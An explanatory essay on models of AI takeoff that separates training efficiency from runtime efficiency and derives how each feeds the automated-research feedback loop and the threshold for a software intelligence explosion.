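# Training efficiency and runtime efficiency as separate channels in models of AI takeoff

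## Training compute, runtime compute and the research feedback loop

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing nearly all of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Economists and AI researchers build mathematical models to estimate how long that would take. Most of these models depend on a feedback loop in which better AI software gives the developer more or better automated researchers, who then improve the software further. If the loop is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computer chips, an outcome usually called a software intelligence explosion.

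Better software can reduce the computing power ("compute") that a developer needs to train a model of a given ability or to run it afterwards. With hardware fixed, greater training efficiency lets the developer build better automated researchers, and greater runtime efficiency lets it run more of them. Some takeoff models combine both savings into a single number for software quality. Others multiply the two, make progress depend on having both, or give much more weight to the researchers' quality than to their number. This choice alone can lead modelers who otherwise agree to different forecasts.

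### What training and running cost

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. In training, the developer feeds it trillions of tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Running the model is called inference. During inference, the parameters stay fixed, and the model generates new tokens one at a time in response to a prompt.

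The standard unit of cost is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted these operations for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Passing one token forward through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP, because each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. So for a model trained on D tokens:

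- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- running compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Researchers still use these figures, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, derives the factor of 6 in the same way. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For those models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, counts only the parameters active for each token in N.

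Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the finished model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. The compute used for training could therefore generate 30 trillion tokens, three times the number in the training data, and this ratio is the same for a model of any size. If the training run lasted ninety days, the same chips could afterwards generate almost 4 million tokens a second, enough for about 300,000 copies each producing about ten words a second. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a similar figure, "probably hundreds of thousands of copies" for the frontier systems of that time, and projects many millions within a few years. This is why, in takeoff models, a huge automated workforce tends to appear almost as soon as AI can do the research at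 all.

The rules of thumb leave out some of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the amount of text in the model's context, which was reasonable for their contexts of 1,024 tokens. In the standard design, the dropped term equals 2N when the context is twelve times the model's internal width, or about 144,000 tokens for a width of 12,000. An AI agent that works on one research problem for hours could reach that context length.

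Counting operations also misses the time that chips spend moving data. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, modeled the simplest case, a single chip serving short requests. Before the chip can compute with the parameters it has to read them from memory, though one reading serves every request in the batch that it is handling. The chip time for each token is the larger of two quantities:

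- p × N ÷ (b × B), the time for reading, where p is the number of bytes per parameter, b the number of requests in the batch and B the memory bandwidth
- 2 × N ÷ C, the time for arithmetic, where C is the number of operations the chip can do per second

When a batch has few requests, reading time exceeds compute time, and each token takes more hardware time than the 2N rule implies. Adding requests reduces the hardware time per token until reading time and compute time are equal. Past that point, a bigger batch only makes each user wait longer.

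### Two kinds of efficiency

Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Runtime efficiency, or inference efficiency, is how little compute a given trained model needs to do a given amount of work.

A developer improves training efficiency if, for example, it removes duplicate and garbled pages from its training text and the model then reaches its old test scores with half as many tokens. This halves D and therefore training compute, but N is unchanged, so the finished model uses as much compute per generated token as before. The developer improves runtime efficiency if it then stores each of the finished model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, without retraining, and the rounding does not spoil the answers. The chips then have half as many bytes to read, so each token takes half the time to generate wherever reading is the bottleneck.

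Many improvements raise both training and runtime efficiency. Erdil describes parallel attention, a design that lets two parts of each layer compute at the same time instead of in sequence. It helps a little in training and significantly at runtime, where delays matter more. A method that reached the same ability with half the parameters would reduce both training and runtime compute, since N appears in both formulas. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds up the compute a model uses over its whole life, 6N for every training token plus 2N for every token processed in use, and looks for the way to reach a given quality with the least total compute. A developer that expects heavy use should train a smaller model on more data, which takes extra compute in training but saves compute on every token afterwards. A fall in runtime compute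 may therefore reflect more training compute as well as better software.

Training efficiency and runtime efficiency can improve at similar rates. Forethought cites OpenAI's measurements of image-recognition systems at constant accuracy. The compute needed to run them fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 15 months for running and every 16 months for training.

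Effective compute measures software and hardware on one scale. Davidson defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. For example, if 2025 software makes training ten times as efficient as 2020 software did, switching to it is equivalent to having ten times as many chips. His definition concerns training, but the same calculation works for running AI systems, because a developer that doubles its runtime efficiency can do twice as much work on the same chips. A figure for effective compute is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it refers to training or running.

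### From running costs to a number of researchers

The cost of running a model fixes how many automated researchers a given set of chips can support:

number of researchers = runtime compute per day ÷ (compute per token × tokens per researcher-day)

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many human researchers OpenAI's runtime compute could match. The paper is a policy piece whose many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. It estimates that OpenAI alone has enough runtime compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. For the number of tokens in a researcher-day, the amount of work a human researcher does in a day, it uses a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the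 daily total by this average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of about ten times in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The method and the figure for tokens come from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, which could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so OpenAI could generate between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of messages people send to ChatGPT, was around 20 trillion.

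Epoch AI was less sure how many tokens to count as one working day. An estimate based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, gives 240,000. An estimate based on the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length gives between 800,000 and 8 million. Combining these approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The denominator is the weak point of both estimates, because the number of tokens a model produces in an eight-hour run measures how much it writes rather than whether it does a good researcher's day of work. Chan and colleagues' figure assumes that AI has reached expert level at running costs comparable to today's. Forethought considers what happens if that assumption fails. The first systems able to do all AI research might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's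 thought, and 10 million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The workforce would start small and grow as running costs fell. If the assumption holds, even the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range would be a workforce far larger than the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, including non-researchers.

### The feedback loop as an equation

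Unlike a human workforce, this one works on the software that determines its own size and skill. Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy model in which every automated researcher writes one paper a month, and papers reduce the compute needed to run each researcher. The model starts with one researcher. Two papers double runtime efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. The next doubling is harder, and takes them three months if it requires six papers or six weeks if it requires three. Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on how fast the research gets harder compared with how fast the workforce grows.

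Most takeoff models express this contest with a single equation, a law of motion for software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. In the toy model it would simply be runtime efficiency.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- E is effective research labor, the total research input of people and AI systems after adjusting for how good they are as well as how many.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to more labor at one time. If λ is 1, twice the labor doubles the speed. If it is 0.5, twice the labor raises the speed by only about 40 percent, as would happen if many researchers duplicated each other's work.
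- β (beta) is how fast further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. With labor held constant and β equal to 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate.

The equation comes from the economics of long-run growth, where A stands for a society's stock of ideas or its productivity. Paul Romer's influential 1990 model made the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers, which is equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 0. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this does not fit the history of industrial economies, where the number of researchers had risen enormously while growth rates had stayed roughly flat. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model, from which the law of motion above descends.

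In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) then looked for the same pattern in particular industries. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, their 2017 working paper calculates that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. The paper measures the number of researchers by how many people research spending could hire.

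*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) converts findings like these into values of β, assuming that λ is 1. For Moore's Law β is about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density raised the effort needed for the next one by about 15 percent. For the US economy β is about 3, so each doubling of productivity made the next eight times as hard. Because β varies so much between fields, economists' figures for corn or computer chips cannot settle its value for AI software. In the simplest takeoff models, the outcome depends on whether r, the ratio of λ to β, exceeds 1.

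In Jones's model the researchers are people, and their number grows with the population, regardless of A. Under full automation, E depends on A, because the software determines how many researchers the chips can run and how good each one is. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how E grows with A, and they find it "frustratingly" unclear how one measure of software quality should weigh gains in efficiency against gains in capability.

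The growth economist Jones asks whether better researchers, rather than more of them, could sustain growth, and he thinks this is unlikely for humans. Schooling makes researchers more productive, but a person can spend only so many years in school, so quality eventually stops rising. AI models have no obvious equivalent limit, although the returns to training may run out for other reasons.

If the developer with 20 million automated researchers makes a tenfold gain in runtime efficiency, it can run 200 million of them, each as able as before. If it makes a tenfold gain in training efficiency instead, it can use the same chips to train a model that would previously have needed ten times the compute. It may then run no more researchers than before, or even fewer, since a larger model uses more compute per token. Each researcher does better research, but there is no agreed unit for measuring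 how much better. How much does E rise in each case, and does a gain of one kind change the effect of a gain of the other?

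## The view that one measure of software progress is enough

The simplest view is that E rises in proportion to one measure of software quality, A, whichever kind of efficiency has improved. Chan and colleagues note that most analyses of a software intelligence explosion use a single variable, and there are good reasons to do so. Many improvements make both training and running models cheaper. A developer can also use a training gain to get either a better model at the old cost or a smaller model that matches the old one and costs less to run. A single variable also gives a simple threshold, r > 1, that researchers can compare with the history of AI and other technologies. With two variables, they would first have to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

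Four papers contain the main versions of this view. Tom Davidson is an author of all four, so their shared use of one variable is weaker evidence for the view than it would be if the papers were independent.

### One software term for two costs

Davidson's 2023 model does have separate requirements for training and running. He takes as his target artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His central guess is that AGI would need 10^36 FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020, and 10^16 FLOP per second to run. A single software term then reduces both costs:

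- effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on training
- number of AIs running ∝ software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on running them

If one measure of software covers both training and running AI, doubling it halves the number of chips a developer needs to train AGI and doubles the number of copies that any given set of chips can run. Davidson defines software progress as better ideas and algorithms for training. Using the same term for runtime efficiency amounts to assuming that the two kinds of efficiency improve at the same rate.

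The assumption makes little practical difference when requirements are this large. Suppose the training run lasts 10^7 seconds, about four months, and the developer then uses the same chips to run the finished model. If software has improved training and running equally, the improvement cancels out, and the chips can run 10^36 ÷ 10^7 ÷ 10^16 = 10^13 copies. That matches Davidson's estimate of about 10 trillion AGIs. If software had instead made training 1,000 times as efficient and running no more efficient, the chips could still run 10 billion. Davidson compares these numbers with the tens of thousands of people who worked on frontier AI software when he was writing, and finds that runtime compute rarely limits automation in his model.

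The assumption is safe because the training requirement is huge. If AGI took only 10^28 FLOP to train and its runtime compute were unchanged, the same arithmetic would give 100,000 copies, or 100 if runtime efficiency had improved a thousand times less than training efficiency. Davidson acknowledges that if training took less than about 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

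Before AGI arrives, better software also affects the amount of research by widening the range of tasks that AI can do and by putting more AIs to work on each one. Davidson assumes that AI can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks once a training run reaches 10^32 effective FLOP, and all of them at 10^36. Beyond that point, no tasks are left to automate, and in the simplified version of the model, output is proportional to the number of AIs running. The full version adds limits from machinery and, for software research, from the compute available for experiments.

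Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different parameter values. The median time from 20 percent to full automation was about three years, and the middle 80 percent of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. He expects the next step, from AGI to AI far beyond human ability, to take less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the labor going into software research by more than ten. The first doubling of software after AGI might therefore take a month or less.

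### Putting both kinds of progress in one unit

Forethought's March 2025 paper takes up the story at full automation, with the stock of chips fixed. In its toy model of researchers writing papers, the only thing that improves is the cost of running them. To estimate how fast real software improves, Forethought had one figure for each kind of efficiency in language models:

- Training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 14 months.
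- The number of tokens a dollar buys, at constant performance, doubled about every 3.6 months from November 2021.

Forethought considers the training figure too slow because it leaves out "post-training enhancements" such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. It considers the running figure too fast because cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce the price of a token. It therefore assumes six months for both, a value between the two figures.

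This judgment is reasonable, but it removes a large gap by assumption. Over two years, doubling every 8 months multiplies efficiency by 8, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 100. Doubling every six months multiplies both kinds of efficiency by 16. If part of the original gap was real, the number of researchers would grow faster than this common rate implies, and their quality would grow more slowly.

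The six-month figure covers only efficiency, and Forethought thinks that new capabilities have mattered more. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3.5 could not, and developers are generally much more excited by models like GPT-4. To measure both kinds of progress on one scale, Forethought counts a capability gain as one doubling of software if it raises the AIs' total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

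That definition makes E proportional to A. The difficulty is then in measuring A, since someone still has to decide how many doublings a given capability gain is worth. Forethought admits that it does not know how to do this even for familiar cases, such as the step from the original GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which was better at holding a useful conversation.

### Deriving the threshold

The condition for an explosion follows from the law of motion, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, in three steps:

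1. Research labor is proportional to software quality, so E = k × A for some constant k.
2. Putting this into the law of motion gives dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1−β+λ).
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, k^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, which Forethought calls a fizzle. Since r is λ divided by β, growth accelerates only when r is greater than 1. In all three cases, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

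When labor and software both grow steadily, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of labor. After full automation, each doubling of software supplies one doubling of labor, which leads to another r doublings of software. Each round of this loop therefore produces more doublings than the last if r is above 1, and fewer if r is below 1.

In Forethought's toy model, λ is 1 because twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, r is 0.63. If it takes one and a half times as many, r is 1.71, and the equation gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. Forethought also considers two cases where the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, progress eventually fizzles, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows much further. With r at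 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Two kinds of gain, one equation

Chan and colleagues ask whether E = k × A holds for each kind of efficiency separately. They first suppose that every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run a system of fixed ability. If A measures this runtime efficiency, doubling A lets the developer run twice as many identical researchers, so E is proportional to A with no further assumption.

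Chan and colleagues then suppose that every improvement reduces the compute needed for training, and that the developer uses the savings to train more capable systems. A now measures training efficiency, and doubling it produces better researchers rather than more of them. E is proportional to A only if the "effective number of researchers" rises linearly with the gain in training efficiency. They call this assumption "potentially questionable" but make it to keep the model simple. Both cases then lead to r > 1.

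To show how fast progress could accelerate, they take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values make r about 1.39. The calculation goes as follows:

1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last.
2. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 = 8.5 times, which they round up to 9.
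3. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency.
4. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The example is cautious in starting from today's pace, with no sudden jump when the automated workforce begins work. It is not cautious about how doubling times shrink. If they kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues say that models of this kind break down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Economists have tested such models on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the example.

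The 4.5-month figure refers to training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say the existing estimates of r for AI research do too. The example therefore falls under their second case and depends on the linear assumption.

### How far the result depends on proportionality

Suppose instead that E rises as A to the power x. Chan and colleagues assume that x is 1, and a smaller x means gains in training efficiency add less to research labor. The growth rate then depends on A^(λx−β), so progress accelerates only if x is greater than β ÷ λ, which is 1.01 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.72.

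The table shows the effect of different values of x, keeping the rest of the example unchanged.

| x | Effect of a tenfold gain in A on research labor | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 29 years |
| 0.72 | 5 times | the same | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.76 times | 17 months |
| 2 | 100 times | 0.29 times | 6 months |

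The linear assumption treats a tenfold gain in training efficiency as worth ten times as many researchers, but the result holds as long as the gain is worth at least five times as many. If it is worth only twice as many, progress fizzles, and nine doublings take 29 years instead of 17 months. No plausible revision of the 4.5-month starting figure would offset that delay.

Chan and colleagues think x might also be greater than 1, since even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They add that nobody knows how similar r is for the two kinds of efficiency, and they think a proper estimate would include both and weight each appropriately.

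### Simulating the explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) keep the single variable and try to estimate how far and how fast it would rise. Like Forethought, they measure software in parallel copies. Software has doubled when the new AIs are as useful as twice as many copies of the old ones, whether the gain came from lower running costs, better capabilities or faster thinking.

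This requires an exchange rate. Drawing on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, they count each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software (x = 2), though they describe the assumptions behind such conversions as speculative. Like Forethought, they estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, which under this exchange rate means that software has doubled every three months. The exchange rate also doubles their estimate of r, although later adjustments, mainly for fixed hardware and for ideas getting harder to find, lower the median to 1.2.

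Their law of motion has one more ingredient, the compute that researchers need for experiments. Research input is labor to the power α multiplied by experiment compute to the power 1 − α. Because compute is fixed, extra labor has less effect than before, and λ × α takes the place of λ. They call this product p, so r becomes p ÷ β. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
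2. Move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
4. Reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its physical limits.

The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a simple version of Davidson and Houlden's model, with α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the extra copies speed up software progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5 times, for a total of about 15 times. The copies add less because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. So even a pure gain in runtime efficiency can have different effects, depending on whether the developer uses it to run more copies or to run each copy faster. A single variable measured in copies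 leaves out this choice. After comparing this result with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden settle on an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

They find about a 60 percent chance that the explosion packs at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about a 20 percent chance that it packs in at least ten years of progress. The chances fall to about 40 and 10 percent for a period of four months or less. A variant that allows for the time needed to retrain models gives nearly the same results.

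"Three years" here means three years of overall progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, so software alone has to supply six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. With the median speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. At r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the next takes 97 percent as long, so progress barely accelerates. At a constant pace, 24 doublings would take about nine months. The three-year result therefore depends more on the initial speed-up, and on r not falling too soon, than on the feedback loop accelerating. Ten years of progress in one year would need both a high r and a long distance to the physical limits.

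An error in the exchange rate between training and runtime gains would therefore not necessarily overturn Davidson and Houlden's more moderate conclusion, though it would change how fast software doubles and how many doublings make up a year of progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They also note that they track effective training compute and do not model specific capabilities.

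### Counting only the copies

Parker Whitfill, whose estimates with Ho supply the numbers in the 17-month example, has a different way to avoid the exchange rate. He starts from a general function for effective labor:

E = Z(H, A × K_run, A × K_train)

H is the number of human researchers, K_run is the compute for running AI systems and K_train is the compute for training them. The same A multiplies both kinds of compute, as in Davidson's 2023 model, so software affects both the number of AI researchers and their quality. Z is whatever rule combines the three.

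Whitfill then assumes that, above some level of effective training compute, an AI system can fully substitute for a human researcher. From that point the function reduces to

E = H + A × K_run ÷ c

where c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Training compute has dropped out. It decided whether the AI was good enough, and now only the number of copies counts. As A rises, the fixed number of humans matters less and less, so E becomes proportional to A and the condition is again λ > β.

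Before that point, quality still matters. Whitfill supposes, as an example, that AI can do a share s of research tasks and that labor is H^(1−s) × (A × K_run ÷ c)^s. Each doubling of A then raises labor by a factor of only 2^s, and the condition becomes s × λ > β. With the values in Chan and colleagues' example, AI would have to do more than 72 percent of the tasks to meet it. Better models make an explosion easier by raising s. Whitfill says he does not have a good idea of the true shape of Z. If AI could not do some essential tasks at all, those tasks could hold back progress however many copies the developer ran.

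Leaving out quality is cautious in one way, because an AI researcher better than a human still counts as only one researcher. It also means r has to describe progress in runtime efficiency. If only training efficiency improved, and developers always used the gains to build more capable models that need as much compute to run as the old ones, the number of copies would never grow and this version of the loop would not start. An estimate of r from data on training efficiency cannot rule out this case.

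Chan and colleagues' two cases have the opposite gap. In each, one kind of efficiency improves while the other stays the same, so neither describes a developer that improves both in the same year.

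## The view that the two channels multiply

A developer that improves both kinds of efficiency in the same year can run more AI researchers, each using a better model. If it runs ten times as many, and each does ten times as much useful research, research labor rises a hundredfold. On this view, the two gains multiply, so a takeoff model that counts only one makes an intelligence explosion look harder to achieve than it is.

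Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly objects to models where A is computational efficiency and labor is compute times A. He thinks they describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats their results as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent at any point, and the best path presumably combines gains in efficiency and intelligence. A model that includes both needs an exchange rate between better researchers and more researchers.

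### Train once, deploy many

*Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), an Epoch AI article, gives one exchange rate. Its argument starts from the fact that a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow. The developer can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. Developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

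Erdil and Besiroglu write output as a function f(T, I), where T is the compute spent on training the model and I is the compute spent on running it. Output could mean lines of code of a certain quality, or research. They make two assumptions:

- **Proportionality.** With T fixed, doubling I doubles output, because the developer runs twice as many copies of the same model. So f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
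- **A constant trade-off.** If the developer divides training compute by x, it can keep output the same by multiplying runtime compute by x^c. So f(T, I) = f(T ÷ x, I × x^c).

The constant c is the conversion exponent. If the developer multiplies training compute by 10, the model can produce the same output with its runtime compute divided by 10^c. If c is 1, for example, a model with ten times the training compute needs a tenth of the runtime compute.

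These assumptions fix the form of the function. Setting x equal to T in the trade-off gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By proportionality, this equals g(1) × I × T^c, and g(1) is just a constant. Therefore:

output ∝ I × T^c

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the result with four models, taking c as 1.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Runtime compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
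| A | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much compute as model A and produces four times as much output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Human economies have it too, because a larger population has more researchers, who improve the technology that everyone uses. An AI workforce has this source of increasing returns and a second one, because extra chips can both improve the model and run more copies of it.

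Erdil and Besiroglu describe a toy economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the new chips go into training and running more AI. Every doubling of the chip stock also doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate of the stock by 2^c. In their example, c is 1, the economy splits its chips evenly between training and running, and both the chip stock and training compute start at 1. The number of chips in this example becomes infinite after π units of time. If better training added nothing, growth would only be exponential.

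That feedback runs through chip production, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. The same output function can describe that explosion, but the answer then depends heavily on c.

### How large is the conversion exponent?

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, "with substantial uncertainty". They rely on earlier Epoch AI work on techniques that trade training compute against runtime compute, such as training a smaller model for longer or letting a model make several attempts. Villalobos (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that repeated sampling and filtering reduces training compute by one order of magnitude and increases runtime compute by about one and a half. That implies a c of about 1.5 for a developer moving compute from training to running.

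He finds more generally that, near the best balance between training and runtime compute, each technique cuts either one by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. This implies a c above 1 when the technique saves training compute and below 1 when it saves runtime compute. The trade-off is therefore a curve, and a constant c of 1 approximates its middle.

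MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite two other exchange rates:

- The AI researcher Andy Jones found that, in a simple board game, each tenfold increase in training compute removed the need for about 15 times as much compute during play. This makes c about 1.18.
- For language models, the best way to spend a fixed training budget is to scale parameters and training data about equally. A model with half the parameters then needs half the data, so it takes a quarter of the compute to train. A fourfold gain in training efficiency is therefore worth only a twofold saving at runtime, which makes c 0.5.

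The way developers divide their compute gives an indirect check. If output is proportional to I × T^c, a developer with a fixed total gets the most output by using c ÷ (1 + c) of it for training, which is half if c is 1 and a third if c is 0.5. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* compared the two uses of compute at OpenAI when its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of that period trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute as a token at runtime. Training one model therefore took about as much compute as running 30 trillion tokens, which is close to the year's output. This roughly even split is consistent with a c of 1, but it is weak evidence because most of those tokens presumably went to customers, and the value of a better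 model to customers may differ from its value in research.

### Research effort growing 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of conversion to estimate how fast AI research effort would grow once it equaled human research effort. Their calculation has four steps:

1. The physical compute in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year and training efficiency improves about 3 times a year, so effective training compute grows by more than 10 times a year.
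2. Doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. The developer can therefore turn a tenfold training gain into ten times as many copies per chip.
3. The physical compute available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year.
4. Research effort grows 10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.

The second step amounts to assuming that c is 1. As support, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to a fall in prices of around 10 times a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. They use this fall only to check the conversion. Multiplying it in as a further factor would count the training gains twice.

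They think 25 is probably too low. Better prompting, tool use and other improvements made after the main training run may add another factor of 3, for a total of 75. The calculation also converts every training gain into more copies of an equally able model, but the developer could instead choose smarter models or longer reasoning where those are more productive.

Most of the 25-fold growth comes from hardware. Growth in chips alone contributes a factor of 4.5 × 2.5, or about 11, per year. If the stock of chips stopped growing and software kept improving at its current pace, the same method would give about 3-fold growth per year, or 9-fold with the later improvements included. The 25-fold figure therefore depends on rapid data center construction and is not evidence that software progress could accelerate without it.

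The figure is also sensitive to c. At a c of 0.5, research effort grows 8-fold a year, and the difference compounds over a decade. In a scenario with no software feedback loop, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training compute to grow 10,000-fold, training efficiency 1,000-fold and runtime compute 10,000-fold, which multiply to a 100-billion-fold increase in research effort. With c at 0.5, the same inputs give an increase of about 30-million-fold. Their main conclusion, that AI research effort would far outgrow human research effort, holds in both cases because human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year.

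### The explosion condition when both efficiencies improve together

Putting Erdil and Besiroglu's output function into the law of motion for software, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, shows what multiplication implies for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. This derivation goes beyond what they state.

With the chips and their division between training and running fixed, effective compute of either kind can grow only through its own efficiency, so:

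E ∝ (runtime efficiency) × (training efficiency)^c

Suppose that both efficiencies rise in proportion to a single stock, A, as in Davidson's 2023 model. The condition then follows in three steps:

1. Research labor is E = k × A × A^c, or k × A^(1+c), for some constant k.
2. The law of motion becomes dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1−β+λ(1+c)).
3. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k^λ × A^(λ(1+c)−β).

Growth accelerates if λ(1 + c) is greater than β. Since r is λ ÷ β, r must exceed 1 ÷ (1 + c). When c is 1, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. Unlike in Davidson's model, better training keeps adding to research labor after AI can do every task, because a better AI model gets more research out of each chip.

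Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general rule that leads to the same condition. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. The rule is to trace every path by which A affects its own rate of improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path, and add up the results. Progress accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. In this case there are three paths:

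- Directly, because further ideas get harder to find: 1 − β
- Through the number of researchers: λ × 1
- Through the quality of researchers: λ × c

The sum exceeds 1 when λ(1 + c) exceeds β. The two gains multiply inside E, so their exponents add in the condition.

Including both gains greatly changes the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues. If c is 1, research labor rises with the square of A, and progress becomes ten times as fast after software doubles only twice, which takes about six months.

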